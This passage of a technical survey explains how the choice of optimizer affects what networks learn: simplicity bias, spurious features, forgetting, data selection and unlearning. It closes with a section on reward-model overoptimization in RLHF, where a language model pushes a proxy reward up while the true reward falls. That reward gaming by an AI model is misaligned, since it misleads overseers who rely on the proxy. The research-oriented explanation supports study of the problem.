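Their theory concerns a two-layer network that separates two classes of points. One class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one high and one low. A straight vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary is bent. Under gradient descent, every neuron ends up responding only to the horizontal position, which gives the straight line. Under the sign steps described earlier, their stand-in for Adam, the vertical position receives as large a step as the horizontal one, and the boundary bends. The gain in accuracy was small,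 at about 0.3 percentage points when both networks had a comparable training loss. (The results on margins concern the end of training, whereas this one concerns which features the neurons pick up.)

The gains were much larger on data with a spurious feature.

| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with a coloured patch, colours swapped at test time | 66.6% | 86% |
| Digit stacked on a photograph, worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
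| Same, after refitting only the last layer | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Artificial yes/no features | 89.6% | 97.9% |

In the patch experiment, images of a zero had a red patch in the corner and images of a one or two had a green one. The SGD network agreed with a linear model on 95.5% of test images, compared with 84% for Adam, so its rule was simpler. In the stacked images, the digit on top matched the label 95% of the time and the photograph of a car or truck below always matched it. The worst group is the set of images on which the network does worst, typically those where the digit points to the wrong label. Adam's network still scored only 14% there and, like SGD's, mostly followed the digit, although its higher score after refitting shows that it had learned more about the photographs than SGD's had.

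For the artificial features, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues compared the two optimizers at roughly the same training loss, the lowest that both reached. The networks still behaved differently.

Networks' preference for simple features can be strong. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Harshay Shah and colleagues trained networks on data where a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. The networks did no better than guessing when they scrambled the simple feature, but remained perfect when they scrambled the complex ones. They report the same result across several optimizers and architectures, so an adaptive optimizer doesn't always remove the preference for the simplest feature.

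### Which property of the data decides

*The Rich and the Simple* and the pixel experiments support the same mechanism, in which SGD concentrates on the dominant feature while Adam and Muon learn more evenly across features. Concentrating on the dominant feature hurt SGD in the patch and stacked-image tests, where that feature was spurious, but helped it in the faint-pixel experiments, where that feature was the handwriting. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues say that richer features are not always desirable.

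Whether an optimizer helps or hurts depends on whether the feature that people want the network to use is faster to learn than the ones they don't. Developers rarely know this in advance, and a large dataset contains many features of both sorts, so the same optimizer could help on some and hurt on others.

A spurious feature also resembles a flaw in the training objective, since using it lowers the loss. The linear theory predicts that a Muon-like rule will exploit such a flaw earlier than SGD would if its signal is weak, but that SGD will depend on it more heavily if it is the strongest signal in the data. So the theory doesn't support a general claim that better optimizers favour shortcuts.

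### Noise from small batches

The linear theory assumes that every step uses the whole dataset, but a small batch gives a slightly wrong gradient. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) argue in *From Parallel to Sequential* that this noise restores part of Muon's simplicity bias.

For a single pattern, the spectral rule keeps only the sign of the gradient. If the true gradient is 4 or 1 and there is no noise, the step is 1 either way. Now add random noise with a standard deviation of 10. A gradient of 4 keeps the right sign about 66% of the time, so the average step is 0.31. A gradient of 1 keeps it about 54% of the time, and the average step is 0.08. The average step is again nearly proportional to the gradient, as in gradient descent. Jacobs and Burkholz assume noise that shrinks along with the loss, and find that for strong noise the learned strength follows

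$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \sqrt{q}\,(s - q)$$

on a clock that runs faster as the loss falls. From a start near zero, the pattern with strength 4 now finishes in half the time of the pattern with strength 1, so the strong pattern comes first again. The gap is smaller than under gradient descent, although it widens with more layers.

The final solution is also between those of gradient descent and the noiseless rule. In the example with the redundant inputs, their result for strong noise gives $a = 0.89$ and $b = 0.22$. The stronger input therefore supplies 89% of the answer, compared with 98% under gradient descent and 67% under the noiseless rule.

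Their experiments partly support this. On a task where only a few inputs mattered, a 20-layer linear network trained on the full dataset with the sign rule reached a low loss with the wrong weights, while training with small batches or added noise recovered the right ones. In a small image transformer trained with Muon, smaller batches gave weight matrices with a lower effective rank, meaning they used fewer directions. In a language model with 162 million weights, the effect was in the same direction but tiny, with a batch four times as large raising effective rank by 0.6%.

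Noise does not always remove Muon's disadvantage. Dragutinović and colleagues also trained in batches, with just 14 examples per batch on the routing task, and SGD kept its advantage. The argument applies only when noise is large compared with the gradient, and tasks whose answers contain no errors may not produce enough of it. Large batches also reduce noise, and in the comparisons of Muon and AdamW described earlier, Muon's advantage held or grew with batch size. Muon may therefore have the least simplicity bias in the settings where it is most useful.

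### When the baseline is Adam

Most of these experiments compare Adam or Muon with SGD, but language model developers have long used Adam or AdamW. They need to know what changes when they switch from AdamW to Muon, and AdamW may already lack much of SGD's simplicity bias.

Dragutinović and colleagues point out that the sign rule, which theorists usually use as a stand-in for Adam, behaves exactly like spectral gradient descent in a linear network with diagonal weight matrices. Their experiments were consistent with this. Adam did worse than SGD when the pixel was faint, and both Adam and AdamW failed on the unseen skip. Neither increasing Muon's weight decay nor introducing the skips gradually helped. AdamW did better when the researchers switched on the heads one after another to imitate gradient descent, but its success depended heavily on the learning rate.

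Direct comparisons of Adam and Muon show smaller and less consistent differences than comparisons with SGD. On the stacked images, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues found Muon ahead of Adam early in training and about level later. Adam did slightly better than Muon on a benchmark about whether one sentence contradicts another, where words such as "not" are the spurious clue, and the two were comparable on photographs of faces. All three comparisons used fairly small networks. Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio (2026), in *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon*, report that Muon reached a lower validation loss than AdamW in a small language model but a higher one in a small image transformer. They conclude that Muon's even treatment of directions helps when a task needs many directions at once.

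Researchers can't yet settle this question by training a large language model with SGD and examining what it learned. Dragutinović and colleagues acknowledge that SGD becomes unstable at that scale and that researchers don't know how to fix the instability.

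## Language models and other networks trained with different optimizers

Experiments on small networks show that the choice of optimizer can change what a network learns. The matched-loss comparison described earlier is the cleanest way to test whether this also happens in language models. Hong Liu and colleagues made such comparisons in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), using simplified datasets on which they could tell when a model had reached the lowest possible loss. Models that had reached it still differed in how well they did on later tasks, depending on the training algorithm, the size of the model, and how long training continued after the loss stopped falling. Flatter solutions tended to do better on those tasks.

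Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on ordinary text, and training normally stops well above it. Most studies therefore train with both optimizers on the same amount of text, and the resulting models differ in loss. Even a small difference matters, because on the AdamW scaling curve given earlier, lowering the loss by 1.2% takes about 25% more compute.

To compare two optimizers fairly at the same loss, researchers need to train the faster one in a separate, shorter run with its own learning-rate schedule. They usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which reduces the loss further. If they instead stopped the faster run when it reached the other run's final loss, they would be comparing a mid-run model with a fully trained one, and the two would differ in more than their optimizer.

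### Tuning and the ranking of optimizers

In 2017 Ashia Wilson and colleagues reported that Adam and other adaptive optimizers often did worse than SGD on new data, even when they did better on the training data. They also built a classification problem in which gradient descent makes no errors on new examples and adaptive optimizers get almost half of them wrong.

A small version of that problem has five training examples, three labelled +1 and two labelled −1. The first input equals the label, so a model needs only that input to predict it. The second and third inputs are always 1. Each example also has private inputs that are 1 for that example and 0 for the others. Examples labelled +1 have one private input each, and those labelled −1 have five. A linear model starts with all its weights at zero and learns to output the label.

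Adam moves every weight at the same speed here, for the same reason as in the earlier example with two weights. The loss reaches zero when every weight has a size of 0.25. The model then outputs 4 × 0.25 = 1 for a positive training example and −0.25 + 0.5 − 1.25 = −1 for a negative one. A new example has private inputs the model has never seen, so only the three shared weights affect the output. Adam's model outputs 0.75 for a new positive example and 0.25 for a new negative one, so it classifies both as positive. Gradient descent ends with shared weights of 0.625, 0.125 and 0.125. Its model outputs 0.875 for the positive example and −0.375 for the negative one, so it classifies both correctly.

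The example proves that the two solutions can differ in a way that matters, but not how often this happens in practice. In 2019 Dami Choi and colleagues argued that many of the reported differences came from tuning. If Adam's constant $\epsilon$ is large enough, Adam behaves like SGD with momentum, so a researcher who also tunes $\epsilon$ should never find Adam doing worse. Their experiments supported this, and when they tuned more settings on one of Wilson's image tasks, the differences in test error between the optimizers disappeared.

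A well-tuned Adam can match SGD partly by imitating it, so a match between them doesn't show that optimizers affect only speed. Every experiment compares optimizers together with their settings and the effort that went into tuning them. In *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of optimizers for language models, Ranganath (2026) lists many other things that vary between studies, including model size, training text, batch size, learning-rate schedule and numerical precision. He warns that a new optimizer may beat AdamW in small models but lose its advantage when researchers tune both carefully at a larger scale.

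*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) compares 11 optimizers on language models with 124 million to 720 million weights, using about 2,900 training runs and roughly 30,000 GPU-hours. When the smallest model was trained on one billion tokens with small batches, Muon with weight decay did best, and five other optimizers also beat AdamW. In longer runs, AdamW overtook most of them, and AdEMAMix, an Adam variant with a second, slower momentum average, took the lead. Optimizers that use only the sign of the gradient did poorly with small batches and much better with large ones.

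Semenov and colleagues also retested a published result that favored SOAP, an optimizer that combines Adam with Shampoo. They trained a model with 583 million weights in a setup close to the original, but changed three details that common software sets by default. They let the learning rate fall to 1% of its peak instead of 10%, used stronger weight decay, and left out an extra term in the loss. AdamW then beat SOAP. Gaps in loss between optimizers are often small enough for such choices to reverse them, so which optimizer is better may depend on these settings. The benchmark ranks optimizers by loss, and models trained with optimizers that rank next to each other could behave alike or quite differently.

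### How models represent numbers

Researchers can compare trained models by looking at how they store a particular kind of information. They have found that language models' embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 contain repeating patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which suit a decimal system. They detect these patterns with a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a sequence repeats at each possible period.

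Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained a Transformer and two newer recurrent designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, on 10 billion tokens of web text. Each model had about 300 million weights, and each design was trained with both AdamW and Muon. For every design, the two optimizers produced nearly identical Fourier spectra, with the same peaks. This is weaker evidence that both found the same solution than it seems, because the same peaks also appeared in an LSTM, in much older word embeddings, and in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

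The peaks therefore show little about what a model can do with its embeddings. To test this, Fu and colleagues trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to read a number's last digit from its embedding. They report scores adjusted for lucky guesses, which convert to these accuracies:

| Architecture | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 75% | 87% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 73% | 80% |
| Mamba-2 | 82% | 79% |

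Muon's embeddings were easier to read in two of the architectures and slightly harder in the third. The 12-layer LSTM, trained with AdamW, scored no better than chance (10%), although its peaks were larger than the Transformer's.

Embeddings can have the same peaks but give different probe results. Suppose the embedding of a number is its last digit plus $B$ times the rest of the number, so that 12 becomes $2 + B$. If $B = 0$, the embedding is the last digit. If $B = 1$, the numbers 3, 12, 21 and 30 all have the embedding 3, so the last digit can't be recovered from it. The average embedding for each last digit still rises in the same steps, so the pattern with period 10 is exactly as strong in both cases. Fu and colleagues proved in general that a peak is necessary for a successful probe but doesn't guarantee one.

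Changing the data or the architecture had a larger effect than changing the optimizer. When Fu and colleagues swapped the numbers in each text for those of another text, the Transformer's last-digit accuracy fell from 87% to 36%. When they drew every number at random, it fell to chance. The 12-point gap between AdamW and Muon is still sizeable, but the models were compared after training on the same amount of text rather than at the same loss, so some of the gap may come from one model having reached a lower loss.

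The same team also trained Transformers only on addition. In one version, the model added numbers of up to nine digits, split into blocks of three. To get each block of the answer right, it had to add two blocks, take the remainder after dividing by 1,000, and keep track of the carry. AdamW and Muon both led to the same peaks and almost perfect probes.

In the other version, every sum was at most 999 and fitted into one token, so the remainder never mattered. A model that adds and takes the remainder after dividing by 1,000 gives the same answers as one that divides by 1,111. The embeddings differed between optimizers and also between two random starts with the same optimizer. With AdamW, the model learned to add unseen pairs in one run but never did in the other. The earlier model whose training data fixed only the sum $a + b$ was in the same situation. The two optimizers agreed only when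 the task left little choice, although two runs for each are too few to separate the effect of the optimizer from that of the starting weights.

### A lower loss without better scores

In *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026), Battalov, Kramin and colleagues trained a Mamba-2 model with 130 million weights, tuning the learning rate separately for each optimizer. They got the lowest loss by using Muon only for the matrix that produces each block's output and AdamW for all other weights. After one billion tokens of web text, this model's loss was 0.116 lower than that of a model trained only with AdamW. It reached the AdamW model's final loss after about 580 million tokens, so training with AdamW alone took about 1.7 times as many tokens to reach the same loss.

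The gap shrank as training went on. On a second text dataset, it was 0.083 after one billion tokens, 0.043 after 2.6 billion and 0.017 after 50 billion, about 19 times the amount the Chinchilla recipe suggests for a model of this size. Battalov and colleagues take a position close to the speed-only view. They conclude that Muon reaches a given loss with fewer tokens but doesn't lower the minimum loss, and that its advantage should fade as training approaches convergence.

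On seven standard tests, without further training, the two 50-billion-token models averaged 41.7% with AdamW and 42.0% with Muon. Muon did better on four tests and AdamW on three. Because the two losses were almost equal, this is one of the closest things to a matched-loss comparison on ordinary text, and it showed no clear difference.

However, these tests were unlikely to detect a difference. The models scored 49% and 52% on a test with two possible answers, and 26% and 25.5% on one with four, about what guessing would give. The clearest gap was on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. AdamW scored 27.6% and Muon 25.5%, with a standard error of 0.6 points each, even though Muon had the lower loss on ordinary text. This is weak evidence of a difference because it is only one such gap among seven tests.

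The loss gap of 0.017 is also uncertain, because Battalov and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at this length. In their shorter experiments, the losses of two AdamW runs from different random starts had a standard deviation of 0.010, more than half the gap.

AdamW and Muon did produce different weights. In a shorter run, the largest singular value of the output matrices was on average 20 times the smallest with AdamW and 9 times with Muon. More even singular values did not reliably mean a lower loss, though. Applying Muon to the input matrices evened out their singular values even more, but lowered the loss much less than applying it to the output matrices.

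### Activations and forgetting

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, trained their models further and found a clearer difference between AdamW and Muon. They trained two copies of GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, on web text, one with each optimizer. The loss on new text of the same kind was 3.010 with AdamW and 2.974 with Muon. They then measured the loss on three kinds of specialised text.

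| Text | AdamW | Muon | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text (as in training) | 3.010 | 2.974 | 0.036 |
| Instructions and answers | 3.483 | 3.235 | 0.248 |
| Mathematics problems | 3.510 | 3.200 | 0.310 |
| Code | 3.264 | 3.000 | 0.264 |

The gap on the specialised text was seven to nine times as large as the gap on web text. The models did not have equal losses, so Muon's extra progress may explain some of this difference. But for that progress to explain all of it, a model only slightly further along on web text would have to be much further along on mathematics, which seems unlikely.

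The models also differed in how sparse their activations were, meaning how much the numbers flowing into and out of each layer were concentrated in a few entries. Liu and colleagues measured this by dividing the sum of the absolute values by $\sqrt{d}$ times the L2 norm, where $d$ is the number of entries. Lower values mean sparser activations. For a list of 100 numbers, the measure is 1 if they all have the same size and 0.1 if only one isn't zero. Activations were clearly sparser in the AdamW model, especially those entering a layer.

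Liu and colleagues trace this to the norms that the optimizers limit. A layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ to produce an output $y$. The sign rule that stands in for Adam limits the largest entry of each update. No entry of $y$ can exceed the largest entry of $W$ times the L1 norm of $x$, which is the sum of its absolute values. They argue that Adam therefore acts as if it penalised the L1 norm of the inputs, and L1 penalties tend to produce many zeros. Muon instead limits the largest singular value of each update. The corresponding bound on $y$ involves only the L2 norm of $x$, and an L2 penalty does not favour zeros.

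The argument is loose, but Liu and colleagues could test a prediction that follows from it. They built two more optimizers from other pairs of norms and trained small models with all of them. Inputs were sparser under the optimizers that involved the input's L1 norm, and outputs were sparser under the one that involved the output's L1 norm. This makes it more likely that the update rule causes the difference, rather than some detail of the tuning.

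Liu and colleagues found that sparsity affected behavior when they fine-tuned the models, that is, trained them further on a small dataset for a particular task. Fine-tuning usually makes a model forget some of what it learned before. To compare how much the models forgot, they tried many learning rates, saved the model at several points in each run, and checked which optimizer gave the lowest loss on the original web text at each level of loss on the new task.

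On all three tasks, the model trained with AdamW and the model trained with Muon each forgot least when fine-tuned with their original optimizer. Fine-tuning with SGD worked fairly well on the new tasks but caused much more forgetting. LoRA, a popular method that leaves the original weights alone and trains small added matrices, was also worse than fine-tuning all the weights with the original optimizer.

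Activations offer an explanation. At the end of the first training, the slope of the original loss is close to zero, so a small change $\Delta W$ to a layer raises that loss by roughly

$$\tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \Delta W x\rVert^2\right]$$

where the average runs over the layer's inputs on the original text. Compare a sparse input (1, 0, 0, 0) with a dense one (½, ½, ½, ½). Both have an L2 norm of 1. An Adam-like update that moves all four weights in a row by $\delta$ changes the output by $\delta$ for the sparse input and by $2\delta$ for the dense one. With 10,000 entries, the change for the dense input would be $100\delta$. An Adam-like update can therefore do little damage in a model whose activations are sparse and a lot in a model whose activations are dense. Muon limits the change in the output for any input of a given L2 norm, so dense activations don't increase the damage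 in this way.

Liu and colleagues prove a version of this, but they assume that activations have exactly the kind of sparsity their argument predicts, and they describe the theory as approximate. Most of their experiments use the small GPT-2 model. They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on mathematics. Meta had trained this seven-billion-weight model with AdamW, and AdamW again gave the best trade-off. They could not run the reverse test at that size because no suitable public model trained with Muon existed.

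The better fine-tuning optimizer differed between networks trained with AdamW and networks trained with Muon. This is hard to reconcile with the view that optimizers change only training speed, because the same fine-tuning optimizer would be better for both if AdamW and Muon led to the same network.

### Memorizing shuffled text

The Muon model started fine-tuning with a large lead on all three tasks, but did not keep it. When Liu and colleagues used the same optimizer for both stages, Muon gave a clearly better trade-off on instructions, a slightly better one on code and a slightly worse one on mathematics. They suspected that Muon makes it easier to memorize examples, so the model memorizes a small dataset before learning the patterns in it.

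They tested this on a mixture of normal text and text with its tokens shuffled. Shuffled text has no grammar to learn, so a model can predict it only by memorizing it. After training, they gave each model 128 tokens of a training text and checked whether it continued the text correctly.

| Optimizer | Training loss | Next token, normal text | Next 16 tokens, normal text | Next token, shuffled text |
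|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.143 | 88.9% | 25.4% | 65.0% |
| AdamW | 1.440 | 90.1% | 29.7% | 55.8% |
| SGD | 2.310 | 93.4% | 40.8% | 32.9% |

The model trained with Muon reached the lowest training loss and was the best of the three at continuing shuffled text, but the worst at continuing normal text. It also began to memorize the shuffled text much earlier than the others. The three losses are far apart, so this doesn't compare the models at equal loss. But if the Muon model were just further along the same training path, it should have been at least as good as the others on normal text.

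Memorizing shuffled text lowers the loss but teaches the model nothing useful, so the experiment is a mild case of a better optimizer exploiting a flaw in the objective more fully. The result depends on a dataset small enough to memorize. The same mechanism may explain the fine-tuning results, but that is still a hypothesis. The result agrees with the linear theory of learning order, in which Muon fits weak patterns sooner than gradient descent does.

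### Which examples an optimizer can use

An optimizer can also affect how much a model gains from better data. In online data selection, the developer draws more examples than needed at each step, scores each one by how much training on it should lower the loss on a small target set, and trains only on the best-scoring ones. The score depends on the optimizer because the optimizer determines how an example's gradient changes the weights.

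Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi (2026), in *OptiSelect*, compared five optimizers with and without this kind of selection. They drew twice as many examples as they trained on, and the target set came from five question-answering tests. These are the average losses on those tests for models with 720 million weights:

| Optimizer | Without selection | With selection | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.995 | 2.891 | 0.104 |
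| AdEMAMix | 3.004 | 2.908 | 0.096 |
| Muon with weight decay | 2.993 | 2.944 | 0.049 |
| Sophia | 3.049 | 3.026 | 0.023 |
| Lion | 3.018 | 3.022 | −0.004 |

Without selection, AdamW and Muon had almost the same loss. Selection helped AdamW twice as much as Muon, which put AdamW ahead. In smaller models, with 124 million weights, selection made Muon slightly worse.

Fan and colleagues attribute this to the spread of the scores. If the developer keeps the better half of the examples and the scores follow a bell curve, the extra drop in loss at each step is about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the scores. When all examples get nearly the same score, selection is no better than a random draw.

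Lion, which uses only the sign of a running average of gradients, often gives such scores. Suppose the average for one weight is 1 and a new example has a gradient of −5. If the old average counts for 0.9 and the new gradient for 0.1, the new average is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The sign hasn't changed, so this example leads to the same step as one that agrees with the average. Exact Muon has a related problem. It produces the same update from a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1 as from one with entries 4 and 1, so an example that changes only the strength of a direction has no effect on the score. The approximate formula that Fan and colleagues used for Muon's scores doesn't have this problem, so their theory only partly explains Muon's smaller gain.

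Training with Muon gave better results when AdamW's rule scored the examples. A developer can therefore score examples by one optimizer's rule and train with another, and Muon's smaller gain doesn't mean that a network trained with Muon can't use good data. If the same optimizer is used for both, changing it also changes the text that the model learns from, which can change the solution as well.

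Fan and colleagues trained each model once, so differences of a few hundredths may be noise. They also measured the gains from selection with both methods training on the same amount of text, but selection has to read twice as much. When ordinary training could use all the text that selection had read, it did better than selection with all five optimizers.

### Differences that later training reveals

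Fine-tuning revealed a difference between AdamW and Muon that their losses on web text had not shown. Small experiments on forgetting gave similar results. On the scrambled-digit tasks described earlier, for example, Pascanu and colleagues found that networks trained with Shampoo forgot least.

In a second experiment, two-layer networks learned the digits two at a time. Every network became worse at the earlier pairs, but accuracy fell much more with Adam than with Shampoo. A lower learning rate for Adam did not help. The Adam network also had more similar internal representations for different digits, so learning a new pair was more likely to disturb the old ones.

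Pascanu and colleagues attribute this to wasted movement. Take the loss $\tfrac12(a+b-2)^2$ with $a = b = 0$. Each weight has slope −2 and curvature 1, so a rule that treats the weights separately moves each by 2. The sum is then 4 instead of 2, and the next step takes both weights back to zero. A non-diagonal preconditioner accounts for the fact that changing $a$ reduces the need to change $b$, so it moves each weight by 1 and reaches the minimum in one step. In a network, they argue, the unnecessary movement spreads the representation over more dimensions and overwrites what the network stored there from earlier tasks.

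The argument concerns any preconditioner that captures links between weights, but Muon, a close relative of Shampoo, doesn't clearly fit it. In the GPT-2 models, Muon produced weight matrices that used more directions than AdamW's. Their average stable rank (the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value) was 115 for Muon and 66 for AdamW. This isn't a contradiction, because weights and representations are different things, but it makes it risky to generalise from Shampoo on handwritten digits to Muon in a language model. Pascanu and colleagues also used one optimizer throughout each sequence, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the amount of forgetting depends on the previous optimizer as well as the current one.

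Unlearning gives another test of this kind. In unlearning, developers train a finished model further to remove particular knowledge, such as private data or copyrighted text, while they try to preserve its other abilities. Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, asked whether the choice of optimizer affects how well the removal lasts. They minimized the sum of two losses,

$$\ell_f(\theta) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta)$$

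where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\ell_f$ is low when the model no longer reproduces the unwanted text, $\ell_r$ is low when it still does well on the rest, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. One model had to forget the Harry Potter books and another a set of BBC news articles. Both belong to the seven-billion-weight class.

One unlearning study compared Sophia, which estimates curvature, with Adam and two versions of Adam that compress each weight's update to 8 bits or 1 bit. The 1-bit version keeps only the sign. Immediately after unlearning with each of the four optimizers, the models recalled about equally little of the unwanted text and had kept similar amounts of their other knowledge.

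Lang and colleagues then rounded each weight to 4 bits, a common way to make a model cheaper to run. Much of the forgotten text came back in the models unlearned with Adam and Sophia, most of all with Sophia. Less came back in the models unlearned with the cruder versions. Optimizers that use no gradients, and instead estimate the slope by trying small changes to the weights, unlearned less precisely, but their unlearning strongly resisted later changes to the weights. These included relearning attacks, in which someone fine-tunes the model on a few examples of the forgotten text. Lang and colleagues therefore combined the two kinds of optimizer, and report that the hybrid unlearned just as effectively and that its unlearning lasted better.

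Lang and colleagues argue that noisier updates lead to regions of the loss that are harder to disturb, which resembles the case for flat minima. Part of the effect may come simply from how far the weights move. If the 4-bit grid has a spacing of 0.1 and unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3 and the change is lost, but a move to 0.37 would survive because it rounds to 0.4. An optimizer that moves more of the weights far enough would look more robust for that reason alone. Lang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a higher learning rate also made unlearning survive rounding better. Rounding wouldn't explain resistance to relearning attacks.

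## What more optimization does to an imperfect reward

Most of the networks discussed so far learned to predict text or label images. Developers also train language models to earn a high reward, and there more optimization can cause a kind of harm that is rare in text prediction.

Suppose that in the training data "tea" follows a certain phrase 70% of the time and "coffee" follows it 30% of the time. A model that gives "tea" the probability $q$ has an average loss of $-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$. This is 0.69 at $q = 0.5$, 0.61 at $q = 0.7$ and 1.39 at $q = 0.99$. The loss is lowest when the model matches the data, and it rises again if the model overshoots. The same is true of any distribution, because the average loss splits into two parts:

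$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[-\ln q(x)] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here $p$ is the data distribution and $q$ is the model's. The first term is the uncertainty in the data, which the model can't change. The second is the KL divergence between data and model, which is zero only when they match. Better optimization therefore brings the model closer to the data.

Now suppose training maximizes a reward of 1 for "tea" and 0.9 for "coffee". The average reward is $0.9 + 0.1q$, which rises until the model says "tea" every time, even if whoever set the reward gave "tea" the extra 0.1 by mistake.

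This contrast has an exception, because developers measure the loss on a finite set of texts and a model can lower it by memorizing them, as the Muon model did with shuffled text. Developers can easily detect memorization by measuring the loss on fresh text, but nobody has an equally easy check on a reward that is meant to stand for human judgement.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict people's choices by giving each answer a score. Developers usually assume that an answer that scores one point higher than another wins the comparison 73% of the time. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, unlike in ordinary fine-tuning, the model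 trains on samples from its own changing distribution. As training continues, its answers become less like the ones people compared.

### Measuring overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first major measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead and treated its score as the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion weights against each proxy and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

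They optimized in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling leaves the language model's weights alone, draws $n$ answers to each prompt, and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, in this case with a standard algorithm called PPO. They measured the distance from the starting model $\pi_0$ to the optimized model $\pi$ as

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

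where the sum runs over all possible answers. For best-of-$n$ they used the formula $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ for the KL divergence, which gives about 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 for $n = 60{,}000$.

The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold reward, counted from zero at the start:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

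The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, but the best-of-$n$ formula, which they chose using data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, extrapolated well to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right at the start of training, because its slope at $d = 0$ is infinite.

Results for individual prompts vary a lot around these averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-$n$ with ten samples chose "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples it chose an answer about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 it chose one about potholes, whose gold score was 0.55.

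### Going further along the same curve

Take the reinforcement learning law with the illustrative values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$.

| Distance $d$ | 1 | 2 | 2.72 | 5.44 | 7.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.36 | 0.83 | 0 |

The gold reward peaks at $d = e \approx 2.72$ and is back where it started at $d = e^2 \approx 7.39$.

In Gao and colleagues' runs, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Suppose a better optimizer covers twice the distance per step and changes nothing else. On a short budget that takes the old optimizer to $d = 1$, the new one reaches $d = 2$ and ends with a better model. On a longer budget that takes the old optimizer to the peak at $d = 2.72$, the new one reaches $d = 5.44$ and ends with a worse model. Both optimizers follow the same curve, so the new one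 does worse on the longer budget only because it moves along the curve faster.

A developer who could measure the gold reward would stop the faster run halfway and get the same model for half the compute. In practice, the developer sees the proxy, which is still rising, and can check it against human judgement only occasionally.

The reward model determines where the peak lies. Under reinforcement learning, $a$ was the same for every proxy size, while $b$ fell smoothly as the proxies grew. Lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example moves the peak from 2.72 to 4.48 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons gave a large improvement, but making four passes over the same comparisons gave none.

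### KL as a yardstick

Reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, and its gold reward also began to fall at a higher KL. Best-of-$n$ only chooses among the starting model's answers, so its KL grows with the logarithm of $n$. Reinforcement learning builds each step on the one before and moves much further from the starting model. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of against KL, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold, but its gold reward reached a higher peak.

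"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" concludes that KL gives clean trends within one method but shouldn't be used to compare methods. Suppose the starting model begins 1% of its answers with "Certainly", and training makes it begin every answer that way. The KL divergence is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, the same as the formula gives for best-of-270 sampling, although the quality of the answers may not have changed. A well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. Two optimizers that stop at the same KL may therefore have exploited the reward to very different degrees, so it is better to match them on proxy score.

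Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula for best-of-$n$ gives only an upper bound on the KL. If a model has two equally likely answers and one scores higher, best-of-$n$ approaches always choosing that one as $n$ grows, and the true KL never exceeds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The formula gives 5.9 at $n = 1{,}000$ and keeps growing. The formula is accurate when the model rarely gives the same answer twice, which is more plausible for long answers than for short ones.

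Developers commonly subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the model near its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but not the gold reward, widening the gap between them. It affected the gold reward much as stopping training early would. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the model from its recent version, and this appeared to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, though Gao and colleagues don't know why.

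### Why the gold reward falls

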